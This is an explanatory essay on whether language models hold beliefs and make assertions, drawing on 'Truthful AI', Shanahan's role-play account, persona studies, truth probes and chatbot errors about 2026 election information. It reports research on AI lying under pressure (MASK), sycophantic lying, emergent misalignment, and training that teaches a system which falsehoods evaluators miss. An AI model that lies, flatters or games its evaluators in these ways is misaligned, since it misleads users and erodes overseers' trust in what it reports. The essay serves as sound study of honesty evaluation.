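# Can a language model believe or assert? The philosophical debate behind AI honesty

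## Honesty requires beliefs, truthfulness does not

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting how a given text will continue. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model inside a program that takes turns with a user. People often call chatbots honest or dishonest. When they call a human speaker honest, they usually mean that the speaker asserts only what they believe. Applying the word to a language model in this sense assumes that the model has beliefs and that it makes assertions. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about both assumptions. One group of researchers proposes to set the dispute aside and ask only whether a chatbot's statements are true.

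Voting information shows why that might be attractive. In autumn 2026, before the US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven AI platforms, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, common voter questions. In October, 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could lead a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step, according to Gardner (2026), *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. McQue (2026) covered the findings for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to a summary of that story, Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were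 later than the real ones.

A voter who relies on an answer like that can miss a deadline or, as States United's *AI and Elections* adds, go to the wrong polling place. The harm to the voter is the same whether Claude "believed" the wrong date or "knew" the right one. Still, it seems natural to ask whether the answer was a lie, an honest mistake or neither, and that depends on what kind of thing produced it.

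### How a chatbot comes to state something

Developers first train a network to predict the next piece of a document from the text before it. The network trains on vast numbers of documents from the web, most of them written by people, so it learns to continue a text roughly as a person might have. The result is called a base model. To generate text, a program uses the model's probabilities to pick the next piece, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. No step in this procedure checks whether the resulting sentence is true.

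A chatbot needs little beyond the language model itself. A program lays out the conversation as a document, alternating the user's messages with the assistant's replies, and the model continues it by writing the next reply. Developers usually train the model further for this role, often by reinforcement learning. Each reply gets a reward, based for example on a human rating or a later event such as a click or a sale, and training makes replies with high rewards more likely. Many current chatbots also search the web and base their answers on the pages they find.

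*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), the main statement of the truthfulness view, describes how a model that has had only the first stage of training can say false things. Its examples come from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Asked for the closest supermarket, it gave the corner of Main Street and Elm Street, which may be right for some Americans but was wrong for the researchers, who were in Oxford. The paper argues that a larger model would not fix the mirror error, because people do write that sentence and a model that produces it is succeeding at its training task. The training text also doesn't teach a model when to admit ignorance, since people write "I don't know" about things that people don't know, rather than things the model doesn't know.

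GPT-3 scored 44% across a wide range of standardised tests, but its confidence correlated strongly with its accuracy (r = 0.81). So something in the model varied with its chances of being right. The debate is about whether that something counts as belief.

### Stated, believed, true

On the usual definition, a lie is an intentional falsehood that the speaker does not believe. An honest mistake is a falsehood that the speaker believes. Belief here means a state that represents something as true, tends to track the truth and guides its holder's actions. Assertion means presenting something as true in one's own voice, rather than quoting, reading aloud or acting.

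Under these definitions, the Michigan answer was a lie only if Claude did not believe the dates it gave and intended the falsehood, and an honest mistake only if Claude believed them. If Claude has no beliefs, the answer was neither. Neither term applies if the answer was not an assertion, perhaps because a chatbot's talk is a kind of role-play.

Evans and colleagues separate the questions with three definitions, in which ∀S means "for every sentence S" and ⟹ means "only if".

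- Truthful: ∀S (states(S) ⟹ is_true(S)). Whatever the system states is true.
- Undeluded: ∀S (believes(S) ⟹ is_true(S)). Whatever the system believes is true.
- Honest: ∀S (states(S) ⟹ believes(S)). Whatever the system states, it believes.

These are the strict versions. Nobody can make many statements without ever being wrong, so the paper also calls a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods. The paper keeps honesty strict because it may be possible to build a completely honest system.

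Take the sentence "Registration closes on 19 October", and suppose a system states it. Four cases are possible.

| Does the system believe it? | Is it true? | Honest? | Truthful? | Undeluded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, unless it believes the opposite |
| No | No | No | No | Yes |

If the system never states the sentence, it cannot break the honesty or truthfulness rule with it, but it can still be deluded if it believes the sentence and the sentence is false. "No" in the first column also includes systems that have no view on the sentence, so a guess stated without hedging fails the honesty test even when it is correct.

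A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, since it believes whatever it states, and whatever it believes is true. The formulas do not imply the converse, because a system can state a truth that it does not believe. Evans and colleagues still say that a fully truthful system is almost guaranteed to be honest. Presumably they think a system could hardly state only truths across many subjects unless it held the information in some form that would count as belief. That is plausible, but it assumes that the system is the kind of thing that has beliefs.

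Suppose a language model has no beliefs. Then believes(S) is false for every S, and the honesty formula requires only that the model state nothing. If its outputs count as statements, every one of them fails the test, true or false, including "Paris is in France". If they don't count as statements, the model passes whatever text it produces. Either way, the test gives no information about how a particular chatbot behaves.

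Truthfulness does not require beliefs, but it does require statements, and a system that makes no statements is trivially truthful. Evans and colleagues rely on a fairly thin notion of a statement. When a sentence is ambiguous, for example, they would weight each reading by how likely a listener is to take it that way. If a voter reads a date in a chatbot's answer as the deadline, an evaluator can check whether the date is right, even if philosophers deny that the chatbot asserted anything in its own voice.

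### The case for truthfulness standards

Beliefs are hard to ascribe to an AI system. Evans and colleagues take no firm position on how to do it, but they expect that a good method would ascribe beliefs that predict the system's behaviour where it acts competently and that correspond naturally to the computations behind that behaviour. In 2021 they found it unclear what beliefs, if any, GPT-3 had. The harm a falsehood does doesn't depend on what the system believes, as the voting case illustrates, so they see little reason to delay a public standard until the question of belief is settled.

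They also have practical worries. A developer who wanted a system free to lie could build one so opaque that nobody could tell what it believed, or one for which the notion of belief made little sense. Training that rewards useful falsehoods and punishes detectable dishonesty may favour systems that are hard to read, even if no developer intends it. There may also be no single speaker whose beliefs could be examined. A company's spokesperson can sincerely repeat something her colleagues know to be false, and the public might fairly say the company lied. A network of AI systems could behave the same way, with less clear boundaries between its parts. The firm that built the network could still be responsible under a truthfulness standard, provided the network as a whole could clearly have avoided the falsehood.

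Enforcing honesty could encourage delusion. Suppose a developer enforces honesty perfectly, but false statements still earn rewards. The system can follow the rule by telling the truth or by coming to believe the falsehoods, in which case it would spread them while being perfectly honest. Training could push it towards believing them without anyone intending this, and an unscrupulous developer could bring this about on purpose, perhaps switching the false belief on only when it is useful.

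This argument works only if AI systems have beliefs that training can distort. So even someone convinced that chatbots believe things has a reason to want a standard of truthfulness alongside one of honesty.

Having set belief aside, the authors define an AI "lie" as a false statement that has been strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards making it true. More exactly, a lie is a false statement that would have followed the speaker's advantage rather than the facts if the facts, or what the speaker had learned, had been different. An advertising system that learns by trial and error which claims produce sales could lie in this sense even if it had only a dim grasp of truth and falsity and its owner had planned no deception. The Michigan answer probably was not a lie even on this wider definition, since it is hard to see how a late registration date would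 benefit Claude or its developer, Anthropic.

### Negligent falsehoods

A rule against falsehoods would be hard to apply, so Evans and colleagues amend it in two steps. The people who enforce the rule do not always know what is false, so the first step extends it to statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, which Evans and colleagues call suspected falsehoods. The threshold depends on the context. A statement that is more likely true than false can still break the rule if its wording conveys far more confidence than the evidence supports.

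The second step limits the rule to negligent falsehoods, meaning suspected falsehoods that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. A penalty would be unfair if all the available information supported the statement, or if no AI of the day could have spotted the problem. The comparison is with contemporary AI in general, not the particular system, because otherwise a company could escape blame by deploying a weak one. The system's reason for making the statement does not affect the judgment.

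An evaluator could establish negligence by comparing the statement with those that other AI systems built for similar purposes produce in the same situation. Alternatively, evaluators could score statements for accuracy and train a set of benchmark systems to predict the scores. A statement would count as negligent if both the evaluators and the benchmark systems scored it below some threshold.

The 2026 election tests come close to the first kind of comparison. Gardner reports that accuracy depended more on the platform than on the question. About a third of Claude's answers about voting contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. This suggests that many of the errors were avoidable with the technology of the day. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the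 study used its developer interface. The nonprofit said its own check found comparable results on the web version. These averages cannot settle the Michigan case, because an evaluator would need to know how the other platforms answered the same question.

Negligence is harder to judge when a chatbot relies on a bad source. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which six chatbots produced more than 3,000 voter guides. The guides frequently contained errors, often because a chatbot had cited a website with wrong information, and those websites appeared to be partly AI-generated. Under the scheme in *Truthful AI*, a chatbot is not negligent if it had good reason to trust its source, though an AI system that wrote the source may be. If the chatbot had no good reason to trust the source, it is negligent. The scheme also counts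 information that the developer should have supplied. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* announced a partnership with the group Democracy Works to display reliable registration and voting information, so for ChatGPT at least, the excuse that nobody could have known a registration deadline looks weak.

The authors object to enforcing honesty alone, but they still see value in honesty. They think a certificate of honesty could be part of a truthfulness standard for systems whose honesty people can check, and that researchers will benefit from understanding and rewarding honesty. They also expect it to become useful to describe some later systems as having beliefs and goals.

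### What a truthfulness standard misses

A system that gets a deadline wrong out of ignorance and one that has the right date but states another both fail the truthfulness standard. The difference does not matter to a voter relying on the date, but it matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to do about the system. Better data would probably fix the ignorant system, while the deceitful one may go on deceiving wherever nobody checks. Honesty tests such as the MASK benchmark are meant to distinguish the two cases.

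Evans and colleagues deliberately leave out motive because it is too hard to verify in a first standard, but they allow that later standards might consider honesty or whether an untruth was motivated. For now, they suggest asking the system follow-up questions, which they call truthfulness amplification. A user could ask whether a day's independent research would change their mind, or whether a trusted auditor would judge the last three minutes of conversation misleading. An evaluator could also search for cases in which a system states a new falsehood to cover an old mistake. These checks would catch some deceit without any theory of belief. But they depend on people asking, and Evans and colleagues note that a system holding personal conversations could tell falsehoods only to the people who know least about a topic.

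Somebody must also decide what is true. An official record can settle a registration deadline, but there is no such record for the effect of minimum wages on employment, and official bodies can be wrong or captured by political interests. The paper proposes penalising overconfidence on unsettled questions and permitting almost any claim that carries suitable caveats. A system could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, if it added that nearly every scientist disagrees. Evaluators should publish their reasons and treat many judgments as provisional, and they could borrow methods from courts, Wikipedia or prediction markets. These precautions are sensible, but they do not remove the risk of capture, which the paper says is worth taking seriously. Caveats can also mislead. If a system known to be expert says it has no idea about a question, listeners may reasonably conclude that the question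 is more open than it is.

Evaluators can enforce a truthfulness standard only by their own judgment of what is true. If developers train a system against those judgments, they reward it for being credible to the evaluators. When the evaluators are reliable, telling the truth is usually the easiest way to earn that reward, but otherwise the system may learn which falsehoods they miss. A rule against explicit falsehoods could also shift the deception to misleading selections of true facts, and people who trusted the system's certificate of truthfulness would be less wary.

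Evans and colleagues accept much of this. They write that once a system understands a subject better than its evaluators, the evaluators must either penalise claims they cannot check, and lose the benefit of the system's knowledge, or accept those claims and leave the system free to lie. Training on checkable questions might carry over to uncheckable ones, but they call this very unclear. They also propose having AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, and developing tools that make a system's internal workings readable, perhaps including an analogue of a lie detector. If none of this is ready in time, they say there will be cause for "extreme concern". The objection is much stronger against a standard for advanced science than against one for polling hours. Using a lie detector would also make belief relevant again, because it would have to compare what a system states with something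 inside the system that represents how things are.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI asks for both honesty and accuracy in its Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. The blogger thezvi lists the rules of a 2025 version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, where "Do not lie" has the same rank as a rule to avoid factual and reasoning errors. OpenAI's own summary places factual accuracy among the basic standards of competence. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) includes avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes, which is close in spirit to the rule against negligent falsehoods.

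If ChatGPT gives a wrong registration date, it breaks the rule on factual errors, whatever it believes. To decide whether it also breaks the rule against lying, in the ordinary sense of the word, we would have to find out what ChatGPT believes about the date, if it believes anything.

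## Shanahan's doubts about belief, and the role-play account

One reason to doubt that ChatGPT believes anything about a registration date is that the language model inside it only continues text. Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) starts from this fact. If someone gives a base model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and it produces "Neil Armstrong", Shanahan says the person has really asked which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of published text, rather than who first walked on the Moon. On his account, the model does the same thing when it completes "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire", even though Armstrong was real and Frodo is fictional.

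Shanahan argues that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. A base model may therefore know which words follow which without knowing the facts they state. It can also predict "little" after "Twinkle, twinkle", where there is no fact to know. He accepts that a base model contains knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but nobody thinks an encyclopedia believes its entries.

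When Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, Bob knows that she is asking and answers "Burundi" so that she will know. If he doubts himself, he can look it up, ask somebody or argue the point. Shanahan thinks belief needs this background. Bob need not have checked where Burundi is, but he must be able to change his mind in response to evidence from the world. A simple chatbot can give the same answer just by continuing a script in which a clever AI answers questions, but it has no way to check the answer against anything.

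### A claim about the word "belief"

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says that he was writing about how to use the word "belief", in the spirit of Wittgenstein's later work, and not about what models ultimately are. When he writes that they do not literally have beliefs, he means that the word is not always appropriate for what a model says, even where it would be appropriate for a person who said the same thing. He rejects the reading that language models cannot have beliefs because they are mere text predictors. That reading is easy to reach because the earlier paper says of a base model that "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction", a sentence that Shanahan kept in the 2024 journal version.

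He thinks the word has its home in scenes like the following. Somebody asks whether a pot is full of water. You walk over, look in and report back, and what you do next depends on what you saw. The more a system can do this sort of thing, the fewer caveats the word "belief" needs. Shanahan orders systems accordingly:

1. A base model is passive. It does nothing until a program runs it, so he finds talk of its beliefs misleading.
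2. A chatbot at least behaves. We can say loosely that ChatGPT "thinks" you wrote a certain paper, but it cannot go and look at the pot.
3. Some models take images as well as text.
4. Some systems can also act, for example by fetching web pages or running code.
5. A system that controls a robot, or an avatar in a game-like world, comes closest to the word's home.

The tool-using agents of 2026 belong on the fourth step. A coding agent that suspects a bug can run the program, read the error message and revise both its diagnosis and its next action. For matters recorded in files, this is close to looking in the pot. A chatbot that looks up Michigan's registration deadline on the state's website relies on someone else's word, but so do most people who want to know the date. By Shanahan's standard, "belief" therefore needs fewer caveats for these agents than for the first ChatGPT, at least on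 matters they can check. He would still be cautious. In the 2022 paper, he considers systems that consult Wikipedia and points out that people check facts as members of a community that shares a world. He also ascribes any belief to the whole system, never to the model inside it.

### Does training on prediction rule out belief?

In the 2022 paper, Shanahan also considers whether training might have produced mechanisms inside the model that deserve to be called beliefs. His answer does not depend on how we use words. He argues that such mechanisms cannot by themselves be sensitive to truth, because the model has no access to any reality outside its text. In his view, further training as an assistant changes little, because the question put to the model is then which likely words human raters would approve of.

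The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein reply that a training goal does not determine how a system meets it. Evolution selected our ancestors only for reproductive fitness, yet it produced humans who track the truth, presumably because an animal does better if it knows where the food and the predators are. Likewise, a network might predict text about the world better if it represents the world accurately.

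This reply shows that being trained to predict text does not by itself rule out having beliefs. It does not show that any model has them, since a network might predict well in some other way, and we would have to study the network to find out. Shanahan could add that the world corrects an animal throughout its life, whereas a base model receives only text. But people wrote much of that text after observing the world, so a mechanism that picks up the information in it could vary with the truth, even if the model has never perceived what the text describes.

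### Simulators and their characters

In 2022 a writer using the name Janus published the essay *Simulators*, which describes a language model as a simulator that can generate any number of characters. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) builds on this idea and treats the simulator as the base model together with the program that samples text from it. If the text opens by describing a helpful AI, the most likely continuations are things a helpful AI would say, so the chatbot plays that part. The chatbot is more like an improviser than an actor who has studied a part in advance, and at any point many different characters, or personas, still fit the conversation so far.

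Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with twenty questions, in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A person would choose an object and stick to it, but the chatbot makes each answer fit the earlier ones without having chosen anything. When the user gives up, it names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, which could not happen if it had settled on one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues note that a hidden written record of the object would solve the problem. Many current chatbots do write out reasoning before they answer.

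So a chatbot can talk as if it had something in mind when it doesn't. We can learn less from the game about how chatbots handle ordinary facts. If you regenerate a chatbot's answer about the capital of France, you will keep getting Paris, so something does stay fixed in that case.

People say false things because they believe them, because they mean to deceive, or because they are making things up without much thought. Shanahan and colleagues hold that only the last applies literally to a chatbot. In their view, it has no voice of its own behind the roles, so it can neither assert a falsehood in good faith nor deliberately deceive anyone, though it can play a character who does either. Suppose a chatbot's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and it cannot search the web or find out the date. Asked who the world champions are, it names France, the 2018 winners.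 In a person this would be an honest mistake. Shanahan and colleagues prefer to say that the chatbot is playing a helpful, truthful person who believes what a knowledgeable person believed in 2018.

They also explain how to tell these cases apart by the chatbot's behaviour. Made-up answers vary widely when the user regenerates them, while answers "in good faith" stay much the same. Deceptive answers may also be stable, but they depend on what the listener knows. A chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer would mislead one buyer about the car's age and another about its mileage, depending on which fact each buyer doesn't know. These tests would work equally well if chatbots did have beliefs and intentions, so their results don't favour the role-play account.

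The paper is about base models. It leaves open how further training affects its account, and says the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down. It still recommends the language of role-play for trained assistants, the models nearly everyone talks to.

### Who would the believer be?

A statement is honest only if the speaker believes it, so we need to know who the speaker is. Suppose a model playing Aristotle says that the Sun orbits the Earth. If the speaker is the Aristotle persona, the statement may be honest. If the speaker is the model, and it represents the Earth as orbiting the Sun, then it has said something it does not believe, though perhaps only as an actor does.

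*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares the things that might hold a language model's beliefs. The model itself, meaning its design and trained weights, behaves so differently from one conversation to the next that no coherent set of beliefs fits it. A particular computer is no better a candidate, because companies move a conversation between machines and run many conversations on each. Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, chooses the conversation thread, which continues even if the company switches models halfway through. He ascribes "quasi-beliefs" to the thread, meaning states that make sense of its behaviour whether or not they are real beliefs.

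Beckmann and Butlin think one model running one conversation is a better candidate for the believer than a thread is. They cite an experiment in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it". A representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line and influenced the words leading up to it. The network carries such states forward from word to word. If another model took over in the middle of the line, it would receive the words but not the plan, and might end on "habit" instead. In that case, a different believer would seem to have replaced the first.

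They also take seriously the idea that the believer is a persona, either within one conversation or across all the conversations in which the same model adopts it. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, warns that a recognisable character is not enough to identify the believer, since different bearers can have the same character.

In a Twitter debate quoted in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, Chalmers argued that Claude "realizes" the ordinary assistant rather than role-playing it. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, asked what the model is doing when it writes John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript. It seems odd to say that the model realises Kennedy. Chalmers's distinction would be easier to defend if the assistant had a special status inside the network that Kennedy lacks.

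### A default persona

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, averaged each model's internal activity for each role, and looked for the main ways the roles differed. In all three models, the largest difference was along a range from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants. The default assistant was almost at the consultants' end.

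When the researchers pushed a model's activity away from that end, it took on other identities more readily. Qwen, told to act as a debugger, normally still gave its name as Qwen. Pushed away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Some conversations also moved models away from the assistant without this intervention. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the assistant when discussing coding or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

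The assistant is therefore more than just another passing character, which counts against a simple reading of the simulator account. But Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties a model to this persona only loosely. They also found a similar axis in base models, where it favours helpful human types, so training seems to build the assistant largely out of characters the model could already play. These findings don't show whether the assistant believes what it says.

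### Does a model come to believe its part?

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this more directly. They had Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen 3 8B take on 15 personas, ten historical figures such as Darwin and five generic types from past eras. For each persona they wrote 120 false statements that the character would probably have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 false statements on matching topics that the character would have rejected.

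They induced the personas by prompting, by supplying up to 32 biographical questions and answers as examples, by ordinary fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, and by a deeper method called Open Character Training, in which the model learns from a written description of the character's outlook and then from its own self-descriptions in character. For comparison, they also trained models on bad medical advice, which makes a model malicious on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment.

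The researchers then used probes, small models trained to tell whether the network represents a statement as true by reading its internal activity. They scaled the probes' scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They also had the model assert a false statement and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree". Separately, they checked whether it would reason from the statement when answering another question. The results for Llama were as follows:

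| Training | Rise in truth score of false statements | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on a persona | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The 0.28 figure is for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people behind them. These statements moved the most. The two percentages beside it cover a wider range of false statements.

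Prompting made Llama identify itself as the character every time, and fine-tuning did so 98% of the time. Yet prompting, examples and ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed what the model represented as true. When challenged, a fine-tuned model often withdrew the character's false claim while continuing to speak in character, as we would expect if it were playing a part. Open Character Training went further, and also made Llama deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

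Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" only as shorthand for these measurements, and they admit that a probe may respond to how plausible a statement sounds rather than to whether the model takes it to be true. The behavioural tests support the same conclusion without relying on a probe. So "role-play all the way down" fits a model prompted to play Darwin quite well, but a model with emergent misalignment much less well.

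The evidence on prompting is mixed. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B ready-made conversations, including one in which the chatbot makes spiritual claims about chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The model's representations of general facts mostly stayed the same, but on the topic of the conversation, its representations of true answers came to look like those of false ones, and vice versa. When the researchers had the model play both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the representations flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. A story with similar subject matter had much less effect.

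Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign of role-play rather than changed belief, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues take an unchanged representation as a sign of role-play. Berger and Dung (2026) complain in *Mask or Mind?* that it is often unclear what role-play views predict, and these opposite readings support their complaint. The flipping back and forth suggests a sharper test. If a model is only playing a part, its representations should return to normal when the part ends.

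### Lying or playing a liar

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to measure lying separately from error. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt pressures the model to say something false, perhaps in a press statement. The researchers also ask the model about the claim neutrally, three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. The model is counted as lying if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief, but not if it evades the question or its neutral answers are inconsistent.

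None of the 30 models they tested, all from early 2025 or before, was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. Among the ten whose rates the paper lists, lying ranged from 27% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but no more honest, so the benchmark seems to separate honesty from accuracy. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, with the pressure removed, whether its earlier statement had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of cases.

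That agreement shows that GPT-4o could usually recognise the falsehood afterwards, but an actor can also recognise, once offstage, that a line was false. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, support this objection with an example from MASK. The prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents after an incident that nobody else knows about, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, while also describing its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK would count this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone.

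Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether MASK prompts were likely to come up in real use. Most of the models rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who would write the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have drawn the models' attention to how artificial the prompts were, so we cannot be sure that the models treated the scenes as fiction when answering the MASK prompts.

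A role-played lie can still hurt someone. Shanahan and colleagues remark that a user tricked into sending real money would find little comfort in knowing that the chatbot was only playing a role. The distinction between role-played and real deception matters more to people who build lie detectors, because a detector that works on a model playing a liar may not work on one that deceives in pursuit of its own goals.

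Smith and colleagues raise a further problem for any test that compares answers across contexts. Telling Gemini "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always brought it out of a MASK persona. But when a prompt had told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it was very hard to get Gemini to give up the claim. A prompt to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that the plain statement had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake, even though it contradicts what Gemini says in other conversations.

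## How to tell whether a model has beliefs

The researchers who had Llama play Darwin judged its beliefs partly with a probe, and Ren and colleagues judged a model's beliefs by its answers to neutral questions. Both methods depend on the assumption that the model has beliefs and that the method detects them. The two main ways to test that assumption are to look inside the network for something that works like a belief and to check whether ascribing a belief to the model predicts what it does.

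### Why not offer a bet?

Economists have good tools for finding out what people believe. If an economist lets Ann choose between getting a dollar if it rains tomorrow and getting a dollar if it snows, her choice shows which she thinks is more likely. To get a number, the economist can ask her for the probability x of rain and promise her 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. She expects to earn the most by reporting the probability she actually believes.

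Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set these tools aside for language models. A model can't collect the money and might not want it, since it may have no preferences at all. In 2024, most models also did little except produce text. But researchers can read every number a network computes, change some of them and run it again from the same starting point, which nobody can do with Ann. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, meaning something inside the network that marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that the network uses to produce its text.

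Researchers usually look for beliefs using a probe. They train it on the network's activity for many true and false sentences, not on the sentences themselves. The simplest kind of probe finds one direction in the space of possible activity, with true sentences towards one end and false ones towards the other.

A successful probe shows that something in the network differs between the two groups, but that difference may not be truth. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. All four come in degrees, and the better a representation meets them, the more it helps to think of it as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model has such a representation, but they think talk of a model's beliefs would be much less helpful if none does.

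### Accuracy

The probe's readings should be mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. We credit models with beliefs partly to explain why they perform so well, and false beliefs would not explain their success. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. We start by assuming she is right about whether it is raining, but we don't assume she is right about monetary policy.

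Testing a probe's accuracy requires settled facts, where truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were highly accurate at classifying sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly" as true or false, but none of their sentences contained "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about as good as guessing. This happened even when the probes had trained on other negated sentences, so they had not learned to detect truth.

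Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, traced a similar failure through the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the stages of its computation. A probe trained on plain sentences about cities was almost perfect on them from layer 4, but it got the negated versions almost exactly backwards between layers 4 and 10. It handled both by the middle layers. Perhaps the early layers represent whether a city and a country go together, and the network processes the "not" later. Probes can therefore fail on negation because researchers look too early in the network.

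Adding negations does not remove every property that coincides with truth. Lampinen and colleagues told Gemma 3 that it was "opposite day" and showed it two reversed answers. A probe trained on ordinary questions scored false answers as factual and true ones as nonfactual. It may have been tracking which answer the conversation called for, which is normally the true one. The researchers then added opposite-day prompts to the probe's training, but the improved probe's readings still reversed in a conversation about chakras.

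### Coherence

The readings should also be consistent with one another. If a model is confident that Paris is in France, it should have little confidence that Paris is not in France. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The probe should also work on sentences joined by "and". Standard theories of rational belief require this consistency. Without it, we could not say which of two conflicting readings was the model's view.

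We can test coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. Collin Burns and colleagues built a method on this idea in 2022. They paired each statement with its opposite, without labelling which was true, and searched the model's internal activations for a direction that assigned the two statements probabilities that added up to 1 and favoured one over the other. In principle, this could reveal a model's view on questions that no human can answer.

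But many other properties are just as coherent. If most Westerners believe a sentence, they generally disbelieve its negation. The sentences true in some imaginary world also form a consistent set. A search for coherence alone can settle on any of these properties. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method, too, was fragile when they rephrased sentences with negations.

### Uniformity

The same method of reading truth from a model should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. This matters because we most want to read a model's beliefs where we don't know the answers, and so have no labelled sentences for training a probe. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might track truth in a more piecemeal way. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them.

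Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found weak evidence against uniformity in 2023, when they showed that the direction representing truth could differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities. Later results vary with the method researchers use. Poulis and colleagues tested statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The largest model they tested had 9 billion parameters, so larger models may do better.

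*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) studied the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the others. They failed, scoring about 0.55, on what the paper calls sycophantic lying, where the model abandons its answer to a science question because a user who claims expertise prefers another. Some of these cases may not be lies, since a model that defers to an expert may have changed its mind. A probe trained on all the kinds of example together, including sycophantic lying, worked on all of them. The paper concludes that the network contains both general and narrower directions of truth.

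Even a perfectly uniform representation need not be a belief. The network might carry the information everywhere and never act on it.

### Use

The last standard requires the model to use the representation as a believer would. Suppose a model must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day, and picks the umbrella. Researchers could then shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now picks the newspaper, it was probably relying on that representation.

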